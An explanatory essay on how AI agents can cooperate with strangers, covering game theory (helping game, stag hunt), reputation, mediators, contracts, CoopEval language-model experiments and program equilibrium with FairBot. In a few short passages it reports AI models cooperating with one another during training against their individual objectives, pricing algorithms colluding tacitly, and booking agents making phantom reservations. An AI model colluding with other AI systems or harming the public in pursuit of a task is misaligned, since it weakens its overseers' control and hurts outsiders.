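# Principles for AI That Cooperates with Agents It Has Never Met or Will Never Meet Again

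## Why cooperating once with a stranger is hard

Cooperation between strangers is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two parties cooperate when each acts so that both end up better off than if each had pursued only its own gain. The usual explanation of how people manage this is that partners who expect to meet again can reward good treatment and punish bad.

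Artificial intelligence (AI) agents, systems that act on someone's behalf, will often lack the repeated interaction that supports cooperation. An agent may deal only once with a counterpart it knows nothing about. It may enter a community whose rules nobody has told it, or have reason to care about events in places it can never reach. The question of what could replace repetition in these cases is fairly new to AI research, which developed around chess, Go and other contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued for a field devoted to problems in which people and machines look for ways to improve their joint welfare.

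### The helping game

Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. They choose at the same time, so neither can see the other's choice first. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Biologists call this the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) defines it with a general benefit b and cost c, and everything below holds for any b larger than c.

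If B helps, A gets 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Either way, A gets 1 more by refusing, which is the amount A gives up by helping. Game theorists say that refusing (or "defecting") strictly dominates helping (or "cooperating"). B faces the same choice, so both defect and each gets 0, when each could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

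A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the helping game, the only Nash equilibrium is for neither agent to help. If both help, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by stopping. If only one helps, it can raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by stopping. If neither helps, an agent that starts helping lowers its payoff from 0 to −1.

The argument only requires each player to know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. A does not have to believe that B is selfish or even rational. So greater intelligence does not obviously solve the problem, since two agents who follow this reasoning get 0 however intelligent they are.

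An AI agent that cared enough about strangers would not face this dilemma. The payoffs in the table stand for everything an agent cares about, so caring about B would change A's payoffs. If A gave B's gains more than a third of the weight it gives its own, the 3 that B receives would be worth more to A than the 1 it gives up, and A would help whatever B did. But an agent working for a principal (the person or organisation it represents) has limited permission to give away that principal's money, and an agent that helps everybody loses 1 to every stranger who gives nothing back. It is also hard to know whether a given agent cares in this way. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) notes that an agent that gives something up for another may value the other's success, or may only expect to profit from it later.

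### What repetition adds

Now let there be a chance w, after every round, that the same two agents play again. B follows a strategy called grim trigger: it helps until the first time A fails to help, and then never helps again. (The mathematician John Nash described this strategy in the early 1950s, in comments on an experiment in which two colleagues of the experimenters played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times.)

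If A always helps, it earns 2 per round. The expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − w), so A expects 2/(1 − w) in total. If A defects at once, it earns 3 in that round. After that B gives nothing, A has no reason to pay for nothing, and both earn 0. Helping is therefore at least as good when

2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, which rearranges to w ≥ 1/3.

Delaying the defection does not change this comparison, because if the game reaches a tenth round, A faces the same expected future as at the start. For other values of the benefit b and cost c, the threshold is c/b. For prisoner's dilemmas in general, *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the totals as R/(1 − w) for cooperating and T + wP/(1 − w) for defecting, where R is the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting alone and P the payoff when both defect.

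At the threshold of w = 1/3, the agents expect to play only one and a half rounds, yet this is enough to support full cooperation. At w = 0.3, cooperation fails because the threat of losing B's help no longer outweighs the quick gain. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call repetition a "rather brittle solution" and describe a similarly abrupt change in a model of agents on a social network, where news of a defection spreads to third parties. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went suddenly from everyone to no one.

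Even a large number of meetings supports cooperation only if the agents don't know which will be the last. If both know that they will play exactly ten rounds, the tenth is a single game and both defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may do so because they fail to carry the reasoning through. Dafoe and colleagues observe that the argument works only when each side has enough levels of knowledge about the other's knowledge, so on this account better reasoners could do worse.

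### Never before, never again, never in contact

The word "stranger" covers three situations that people often run together, and each removes something different.

Two agents that have never met have no record of each other's conduct and don't know each other's conventions. They may still interact many times, and an agent using grim trigger needs no history, because it starts by cooperating and then responds to what the other does. The danger is that each may do what seems sensible to it, yet their actions may conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports an experiment on this with two driving agents. One was a language model fine-tuned on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other was fine-tuned on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,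 compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. The failure rate itself means little, because the experiment was designed to produce the conflict and used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. But it shows that mismatched conventions can cause failure even when neither agent is incompetent or selfish.

Agents that will never meet again may know each other well, like two firms settling a last invoice after twenty years of trade, but they can't reward or retaliate against each other later. In the helping game, w is 0 and the sum above is 2 against 3, even if both agents have always cooperated in the past. Some of the most serious choices are made only once, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out about nuclear war.

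Agents that are never in contact lose much more. Neither can send a message, sign a contract, examine how the other works or find out afterwards what the other did. They also cannot pay each other, so each would have to do something where it is that the other would value if it knew. Each can rely only on what it can work out about the other by reasoning.

From here on, a one-off encounter means an interaction whose parties have no shared past and expect no shared future. It combines the first two losses, but the parties are still in contact. This helps considerably because they can talk, reveal their code or call in a third party before they choose.

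### When both sides want the same outcome

Some failures between strangers look like those in the helping game but have a different cause. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0.

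Neither hunter is tempted to exploit the other. If A expects B to hunt stag, A does best to hunt stag too, so hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, as is hunting hare separately. But A doesn't know which B will choose. If B hunts stag with probability p, A's expected payoff from hunting stag is 4p, which beats the guaranteed 3 from hunting hare only when p is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, hunts hare. Game theorists therefore call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium.

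Talk helps in a stag hunt. Dafoe and colleagues explain that if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the speaker then does best by keeping its word. A promise to help in the helping game doesn't create this incentive, because an agent that has persuaded its partner to help still gains 1 by not helping in return.

The two games are more closely related than this suggests, because repetition turns the helping game into a stag hunt. Suppose w is 1/2 and each agent chooses either grim trigger or constant defection for the whole relationship. Two grim-trigger players earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 0. When the two plans meet, the defector earns 3 and the grim-trigger player loses 1 in the first round, then stops helping. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, and an agent should choose grim trigger only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely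 to do the same. So even agents that may meet again have an equilibrium selection problem, because they must somehow settle on one of several stable outcomes.

The two kinds of failure will probably change differently as AI systems become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to become rarer as the systems get better at communicating and modelling each other. They are less hopeful about agents with different goals, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interests.

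### Two ways to weigh a choice

The argument for defecting in a single round compares A's options while holding B's choice fixed. That seems reasonable if the two choices are unrelated. But suppose B is a copy of A, running the same program on the same information. Philosophers disagree about what A should do in that case, depending on which of two theories of rational choice they accept.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act causes. A's choice doesn't affect B's, so the chance that B helps, q, is the same whether A helps or refuses. Helping is worth 3q − 1 to A and refusing is worth 3q, so refusing is better by 1 for every value of q, even if B is a copy of A.

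Under evidential decision theory, an agent should consider what its choice is evidence for, including what similar agents will do. A needs two probabilities: the chance that B helps if A helps, and the chance that B helps if A does not. If B is a perfect copy of A, these are 1 and 0, so helping is worth 2 and refusing is worth 0. If B is a near-copy that makes the same choice as A nine times in ten, helping is worth 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 and refusing is worth 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

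The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* takes the causal side, describing cooperation between psychological twins who have no contact as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one. Defenders of the evidential view answer that agents who reason their way tend to get 2, while causal reasoners facing their own copies get 0. Philosophers have argued over this since 1969 without settling it. Against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to A's, defecting is the better choice under both theories.

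### Why the problem grows with capable AI

Exact copies are a thought experiment for people but ordinary for software. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances, and Conitzer and Oesterheld add that different people may use near-copies of the same agent to deal with one another. There are also many cases between an exact copy and a complete stranger because, as Perrault and Wilder stress, developers can copy an agent, branch it and fine-tune the branches.

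The same fact may make repetition less effective even where there are further rounds. Retaliation deters A only if A cares what happens to whoever suffers it. An instance that has no special concern for its later continuations has little reason to fear their bad reputation, so a high w makes no difference to it. It is unclear how current systems regard their copies. Perrault and Wilder discuss recent incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual instance's chance of success. The public evidence does not settle whether those models valued each other's success or were pursuing a shared goal.

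Some counterparts will come from other developers. These agents will not have trained together, and each may have goals or conventions that the other cannot check. Some encounters will also end before a second round, for example because the agents have to act within a split second or are so far apart that a reply would arrive too late. Clifton (2020) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that the losses from failed bargaining could grow massively as the parties become more powerful. This is a forecast that nobody has measured, but more powerful parties seem unlikely to have less to lose.

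Alignment, the work of making an AI system act on its principal's wishes, does not resolve all these difficulties. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its agent, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between principals whose wishes differ.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which neither side is malicious. Two charitable funds, each managed by an AI, are each deciding where to send their last $10,000. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both clean streets, each fund gets 30,000 units of what it values. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because each also benefits from the other's donation. But a fund that cleans streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is the helping game with a benefit of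 2 instead of 3. Whatever the other fund does, each AI serves its own donors better by cleaning streets, so both do, and each fund gets 30,000 units when it could have had 40,000.

Their other example comes closer to full agreement. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service's quality is the lower of the two levels, and quality is all that people want from it. The agents want quality too, but whichever picks the lower level also gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. At 7 and 7, each agent gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does best to go to 5, and the undercutting continues down to the only equilibrium, at 0 and 0, where the service is worthless and each agent gets 2. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but on a longer scale the same bonus can be as small a share of the whole as one likes,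 and the undercutting still continues to 0. The example also fits two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the groups' interests differ only a little.

There are five main views of how to build agents that do better than this without relying on repetition:

1. Give the encounter rules that reward cooperation, such as contracts or a reputation that outlasts the meeting, so that helping pays even for agents that care only about their own side.
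2. Let agents inspect each other before they act, so that each can make its help depend on how the other decides.
3. Cooperate with agents that decide as you do, on the ground that similar reasoners will probably make the same choice (an idea known as superrationality), even when no contact is possible.
4. Train agents with varied partners until their cooperation carries over to partners they have never met.
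5. Build agents that can learn or work out the rules of another society and then act on them.

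## First view: give the encounter rules that reward cooperation

The first view changes the situation in which agents meet and leaves their values alone. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the computer scientist Emanuel Tewolde describes a platform where AI agents from different companies buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate agreements. The platform's designer may have little control over what the agents want. A company can train its own agent to be considerate, but it can't make other companies do the same, and Tewolde does not want to rely on agents still following an instruction to sacrifice payoff when they are under strong pressure to perform. The designer does control the rules of the encounter, such as what the agents can find out about each other and which agreements they can sign.

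A rule of this kind is a cooperation mechanism if it makes cooperation worthwhile even for agents that care only about their own outcomes. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions. Agents must remain free to act as they would have without the mechanism, and the mechanism must not bring in value from outside, as a platform that paid agents for helping would. Some familiar arrangements don't qualify. In the helping game, agents still gain by refusing even if they talk beforehand or a third party recommends what each should do. If one agent commits to its choice first, the other does best to refuse.

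### How reputation, mediation and contracts work

Under a reputation system, A may never meet B again, but it will meet others who know how it treated B. Suppose that after each encounter A has a chance w of meeting another stranger, and that each new stranger has a chance q of seeing A's record and refuses to help if the record is bad. An agent that always helps earns 2 per encounter. An agent that always refuses earns 3 from its first partner, and after that it earns 3 only from partners who haven't seen its record. Helping is at least as good when

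2/(1 − w) ≥ 3 + 3(1 − q)w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w × q ≥ 1/3.

If everyone sees the record, this is the same threshold as for repeated encounters with a single partner. If A is 90% likely to have another encounter, its partners must see the record at least 37% of the time.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a bad record. Suppose A cheats B, and C then refuses to help A in response. C's record now shows a refusal, and D, who meets C next, needs to know whether C had a good reason. A rule known as standing deals with this. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help a partner who is in good standing. To apply the rule, D has to know C's history, the histories of C's partners, the histories of those partners' partners, and so on.

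A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its choice, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the helping game, the mediator could help on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and refuse on behalf of the one that delegates if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too. If A acts for itself instead, the mediator refuses for B, and A gets 0 by refusing or −1 by helping. If B doesn't delegate but A does, the mediator refuses on A's behalf, which is what A would have done anyway. So A never loses by delegating, and it gains 2 if B delegates as well. The mediator makes each agent's help depend on the other's, which two agents choosing at the same time can't do for themselves, and it does this without moving money or punishing anyone.

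A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which either agent owes the other 1.5 if it does not help. If neither helps, the two debts cancel.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A does not help** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B helps, A now gets 2 by helping and 1.5 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 0.5 by helping and 0 by refusing. Helping is better by 0.5 either way, and any penalty above 1 would also make it the better choice in both cases. Both agents therefore help, nobody pays the penalty, and each ends up with 2. Without the contract each would get 0, so both have a reason to sign.

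Both agents have to agree before the contract binds either of them. This matters because agents who can each commit to payments without the other's consent do not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as the economists Jackson and Wilkie showed in a 2005 result cited by Tewolde and colleagues. The two sides also need something that both value and can hand over. Money works well, but an object with sentimental value for only one of them does not.

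### What language models did with these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, each of these four mechanisms has an equilibrium that gives the players the better outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this requires that further rounds be likely enough. The proof uses strategies like grim trigger, in which any departure from the better outcome sends everyone back to the worse equilibrium. The new equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that if someone departs, carrying out the threat is in the others' interest. For reputation, subgame perfection is proved only when agents can trace the histories of their partners' partners. When agents see just their partner's own record, the proof establishes only an ordinary Nash equilibrium,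 in which the threat need not be credible.

The theorem does not rule out an equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects because they expect everyone else to do the same. The paper therefore tested how six language models would behave, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played one another in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a game of contributing to a common pool, a game of investing with a partner who may keep the returns, and a pricing game in which each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. Under mediation and contracts, each player drafted a proposal, the players voted, and each then chose whether to play under the winning one. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

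In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.227 | not available |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

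Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Contracts recovered most of what the models lost by defecting, but the gains were uneven, with Gemini without reasoning scoring 1.138 and Claude 0.557. A player in these games can average more than 1 only if another gets less than 1, so part of Gemini's score came at its partners' expense. The paper describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

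The last column comes from a simulation of competition between the models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more against the current population grew as a share of it. Without a mechanism, this removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, competition favoured the models that cooperated well. This is encouraging because it suggests that competition can support cooperation under the right rules. But the simulation included only the same six models, and none was built to look for loopholes in a contract.

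All six models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones would probably do better with contracts and mediators, since the weaker models accounted for much of the shortfall. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored only 0.243, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85.

It is less clear that newer models would do better with reputation. That mechanism requires the least from two strangers, because neither has to sign anything. Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to read a history, work out what it predicts and decide how to respond. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies appeared in the models' reasoning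 in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more often than under the other mechanisms. Showing the models the histories of their partners' partners, which the theorem requires, lowered their scores.

Some of the results suggest that the models were not responding to the incentives. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more under the reputation mechanism when further rounds were less likely, the reverse of what the formula w × q ≥ 1/3 implies. Tewolde cautions that his team tested only particular versions of each mechanism. The team's reputation systems gave agents no shared norm for interpreting a history, and other systems might work better.

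### Judging a partner across games that never repeat

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent with a definite way of reading other agents' histories. Their Bayesian Reciprocator cares about other players' payoffs, but only as far as it believes that they follow the same rule as it does. Its utility is

U = R + Σ Rⱼ × Bⱼ,

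where R is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bⱼ is the probability it assigns to j having the same utility function. If it can pay 1 to give a stranger 3, and it believes with probability p that the stranger is a reciprocator too, it values helping at 3p − 1. It therefore helps when p is above 1/3. Since it starts with p at 1/2, it begins by helping.

It then learns from what others do. It splits the other half of its initial belief between a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values everyone's payoff equally. Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and watches Alice make her first choice. If she pays 1 to give 3, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator rises to about two thirds, because a selfish player would have kept the money. If she keeps it, his belief falls below 5% (assuming the 2.5% rate of accidental actions used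 in most of the paper's simulations). Her refusal tells him much less if he had just refused to help her, because a reciprocator who had lost faith in him would also refuse. Bob therefore has to keep track of what Alice believes about him to interpret her choice correctly.

This method doesn't require the same game to come up twice. The tests used randomly generated games whose costs, benefits, options and number of players kept changing. In one set of simulations, no two players ever met more than once. Reciprocators came to dominate the population when others could observe enough of the encounters, and selfish players dominated when observation was rare. Reciprocators tolerated accidental actions at rates above 20%, but selfish players won once the rate of observation errors reached 7.5%. Observation errors were much more harmful because they leave observers with different beliefs, which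 each wrongly assumes the others share, whereas everyone watching an accidental action sees the same thing.

The Bayesian Reciprocator belongs only partly to the first view, because its designer relies on others observing the agent but also chooses what it values. The authors call it "parochial", since it cares only about players it recognises as its own type. The one-off simulations had populations of just ten and included no other kind of conditional cooperator, so it is uncertain how well it would cooperate with a well-meaning stranger built to a different design.

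### The chance of meeting again

People are often generous in encounters that look final. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of tipping in a restaurant abroad that one never plans to visit again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, explain this generosity by the fact that nobody can be certain an encounter is final when it happens, since there is some chance of meeting again while both parties live. An agent that helps someone it never sees again wastes one act of help, but if it refuses someone it would have met many times, it may lose the much larger benefits of a whole relationship.

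Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that a meeting with B is the first of twenty, and that B will go on helping only if A helps now. Helping keeps open a 10% chance of 19 more rounds worth 2 each, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 19 × 2 = 3.8. A gives up only 1 by helping, so refusing is better only if the chance of those further rounds is below 1/38, or about 2.6%. This assumes that B reciprocates. If some strangers never help, then at a 10% chance of further rounds, at least 26% of strangers must reciprocate for helping to be worthwhile.

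Delton and colleagues simulated how such bets would evolve in populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Helping gave the partner three times what the helper gave up, as in the helping game. Half of the pairs met once and half met repeatedly, and each agent had an imperfect clue about which kind of pair it was in. Agents in the first generation hardly ever cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-off, and that belief was wrong only 16% of the time. Their descendants still evolved to cooperate in 87% of the encounters they believed to be one-off when repeated relationships averaged five rounds, and in 96% when they averaged ten. When a clearer clue reduced the chance of error to 7%, agents still cooperated in 47% of these encounters with a ten-round average.

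Later work has cast doubt on how general this result is. In the original model, an agent that cooperates always plays tit-for-tat, helping first and then copying its partner's last move, and it can't change its approach if it learns more about how long the relationship will last. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, found that one-off cooperation no longer evolves reliably if agents can respond to such information. They also cite Zefferman's 2014 finding that it does not evolve reliably if agents can use strategies other than tit-for-tat. Delton and Krasnow (2014) treated Zefferman's paper as support for their own result in their commentary on it, *An independent replication*. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, concluded that repeated interaction does not reliably support cooperation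 even in the present, once models include "ambiguous" reciprocal strategies, a class they usually leave out.

This dispute is mostly about how human generosity evolved. An AI designer can build the calculation directly into an agent, so it matters more whether the calculation's assumptions hold for AI. One assumption is that A and B will recognise each other if they meet again, but software that can change its name may not be recognised. Another is that they are likely enough to meet again. An agent that its owner will delete after one transaction can be much surer than any traveller that it won't meet its counterpart again. But the owner may deal with that counterpart again, and an agent that serves its owner's interests should count those future dealings too.

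### Designing institutions along with agents

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't make AI cooperative by making it more capable and leaving the rules of interaction until later. They call most current AI development "solipsistic" because developers treat the world as something that doesn't react. Developers train a model on fixed data, tune it against a fixed measure of reward and test it on fixed benchmarks. They assume that the model's behaviour won't change the process that produces its data, and that the world after release will resemble the world in training. They also treat other agents as patterns to predict, although those agents will respond to what the model does.

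The standard formal model of a single decision-maker, the Markov decision process, makes these assumptions. An agent that takes action a in state s reaches a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on the agent's overall policy. But once developers release a system, people, firms and other AI systems notice its policy and adjust, so P then depends on the policy. A policy that exploits some regularity gives others a reason to change the behaviour that produces it, and heavier exploitation makes the regularity disappear sooner.

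Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system did exactly what its developers asked.

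The authors think that even a very capable system could not predict how everyone else will adapt. A powerful new system creates situations with no precedent in its data, people change their behaviour once they know a system is predicting it, and there are too many combinations of people, institutions and algorithms to model. They add that people in an open society would not accept decisions they had no part in, even if those decisions were based on correct predictions.

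Another objection is that competition will produce cooperative AI by itself, because users and regulators will abandon systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues reply that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with identifiable partners and reputations that follow cheaters. AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or deploy them through shells that hide who is responsible. The selection results from CoopEval fit this reply, since competition raised cooperation nearly to its maximum when the rules rewarded cooperation and lowered it when they did not.

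The authors want researchers to design institutions and agents together. In a market for AI agents, the rules for bidding, communication and reputation could adapt as the agents learn and change. Digital institutions could also classify behaviour fast enough to keep up with the agents, giving them all a common standard for what counts as a breach. This is close to the shared norm that Tewolde's reputation systems lacked. The authors also want each system tested against counterparties that adapt to it.

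The case for better institutions seems stronger than the claim in the paper's title. The argument shows that skill acquired in a fixed world does not guarantee cooperation, but not that cooperation is unlikely. The paper gives examples of failures, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without explicit agreement, but does not measure how often they occur. The language models in CoopEval also did quite well once they had suitable rules, many of which they wrote themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

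### When there is no common authority or no observer

The software that ran the CoopEval games also enforced the contracts, so the score of 0.801 assumes perfect enforcement. Suppose A and B sign the contract with the penalty of 1.5, and B refuses after A has helped. B now has 3 and owes 1.5, but if nobody can make B pay, it does better to keep all 3. If A foresees this, the contract gives it no reason to help. A second contract that penalised B for breaking the first would also need to be enforced. A and B could each deposit 1.5 with a third party before they choose, but both would then have to trust whoever held the deposits. A mediator needs the same trust, and it must also be able to act for both of them.

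This is manageable inside a single legal system or on a single platform. The two charitable funds described earlier, each tempted to clean its own town's streets, could sign a contract that a court would enforce. Agents from two societies with separate laws have no such court. Their societies could create one by treaty, and each would have a reason to respect its rulings if it expected to deal with the other again. But then cooperation still depends on repetition, now between the societies. Reputation also depends on a continuing community, even if no two of its members meet twice. The first view is therefore most convincing for encounters that are one-off for the two agents but happen inside a system that will outlast them. A system that enforces agreements well can also enforce harmful ones, including agreements to collude against outsiders.

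When no one can observe the encounter, q is 0 in the formula for reputation, and no value of w is high enough. A Bayesian Reciprocator would still help a stranger because of its initial belief, but selfish players outcompete it under these conditions. The agents may still have a reason to cooperate if they can't be sure they are alone. Delton and colleagues note that an agent can be wrong that no one is watching, just as it can be wrong that it will never meet a partner again. If A values its reputation at 38 and a single witness could ruin that reputation, a 3% chance of a witness is enough to justify giving up 1 to help.

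None of this applies to agents that can never be in contact, since they share no witnesses or third parties. Agents that can communicate but share no authority are in a better position, since each may be able to show the other how it makes decisions.

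## Second view: let agents inspect each other before they act

An agent that can see how others decide can choose to help only those that will help in return. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that an agent benefits from being this kind. He contrasted a straightforward maximiser, which always does what is best for itself in the situation at hand, with a constrained maximiser, which cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate. If others can read dispositions well enough, they will cooperate with the constrained maximiser but not with the straightforward one.

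How well is well enough? Suppose a share r of the agents playing the helping game are constrained maximisers. Each recognises another of its own kind with probability p, and mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one with probability q. Meeting its own kind, a constrained maximiser expects to receive 3p and pay p, for a gain of 2p. Meeting a straightforward maximiser, it expects to lose q. A straightforward maximiser expects 3q from a constrained one and nothing from its own kind. Being constrained is therefore better when

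2rp − (1 − r)q > 3rq, which rearranges to p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

If half of all agents are constrained, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when they are more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own. If only a tenth are constrained, they must be more than six times as likely. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, straightforward maximisers do at least as well in any population. If agents can't tell the two kinds apart at all, p equals q and constrained agents never do better.

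Many philosophers accept that acquiring the disposition can be rational but deny that acting on it is, since a constrained maximiser that has already secured its partner's help would still gain 1 by refusing to help in return. The dispute is less pressing for software, because a designer can write the disposition into a program, which will then carry it out.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea. Two principals each submit a program, and each program receives the other's source code as input and chooses whether to help. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither principal would gain by submitting a different one.

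The simplest cooperative example is a program that helps if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise refuses. If both principals submit it, both programs help and each side gets 2. If A's principal submits anything else, B's program refuses, and A gets 0 at best. Neither principal can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. B's program takes A's program as input, so changing A's program causes B's to act differently. Even a causal decision theorist would therefore submit the copy-testing program, since the argument does not treat A's choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do.

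But if B's programmer renames a variable or adds a space, the texts no longer match. Both programs refuse and each side gets 0, although nothing about how they decide has changed. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the AIs managing their two charitable funds might need different code just because the funds support different causes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of copy-testing programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A principal could add a list of other acceptable programs, but then somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

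Another idea is for each program to run the other and copy what it does. But then A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple fix, which Oesterheld published in 2019. The program helps outright 1% of the time, and otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations runs for about 100 levels on average and always ends in a decision to help, which every level above copies. An opponent that always refuses gets help 1% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.03, when it could have had 2 by helping.

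### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Arithmetic is enough because logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers.

When FairBot meets FairBot, each helps only if it can prove that the other helps, so mutual refusal looks just as consistent as mutual help. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, determines which one happens. It concerns sentences of the form "if this claim has a proof, then it is true". A formal system that includes arithmetic usually cannot prove such a sentence about its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, whenever it can, it can also prove the claim itself.

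If arithmetic could prove that both FairBots help, each would have its proof that the other helps, and so both would help. Arithmetic can prove this whole if-then statement from their code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both FairBots help, and so they do.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot helps the second, B the statement that the second helps the first, and □ mean "there is a proof that".

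1. □B → A and □A → B, from the definition of FairBot.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), combining the two parts of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

The outcome depends on FairBot needing a proof before it helps. Two copies of a program that helps unless it can prove its opponent will refuse end up refusing each other, by the same argument in reverse, even though that program sounds friendlier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the open problem of what happens when this program meets a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length. It gives a computer-checked proof that the program helps and FairBot refuses.

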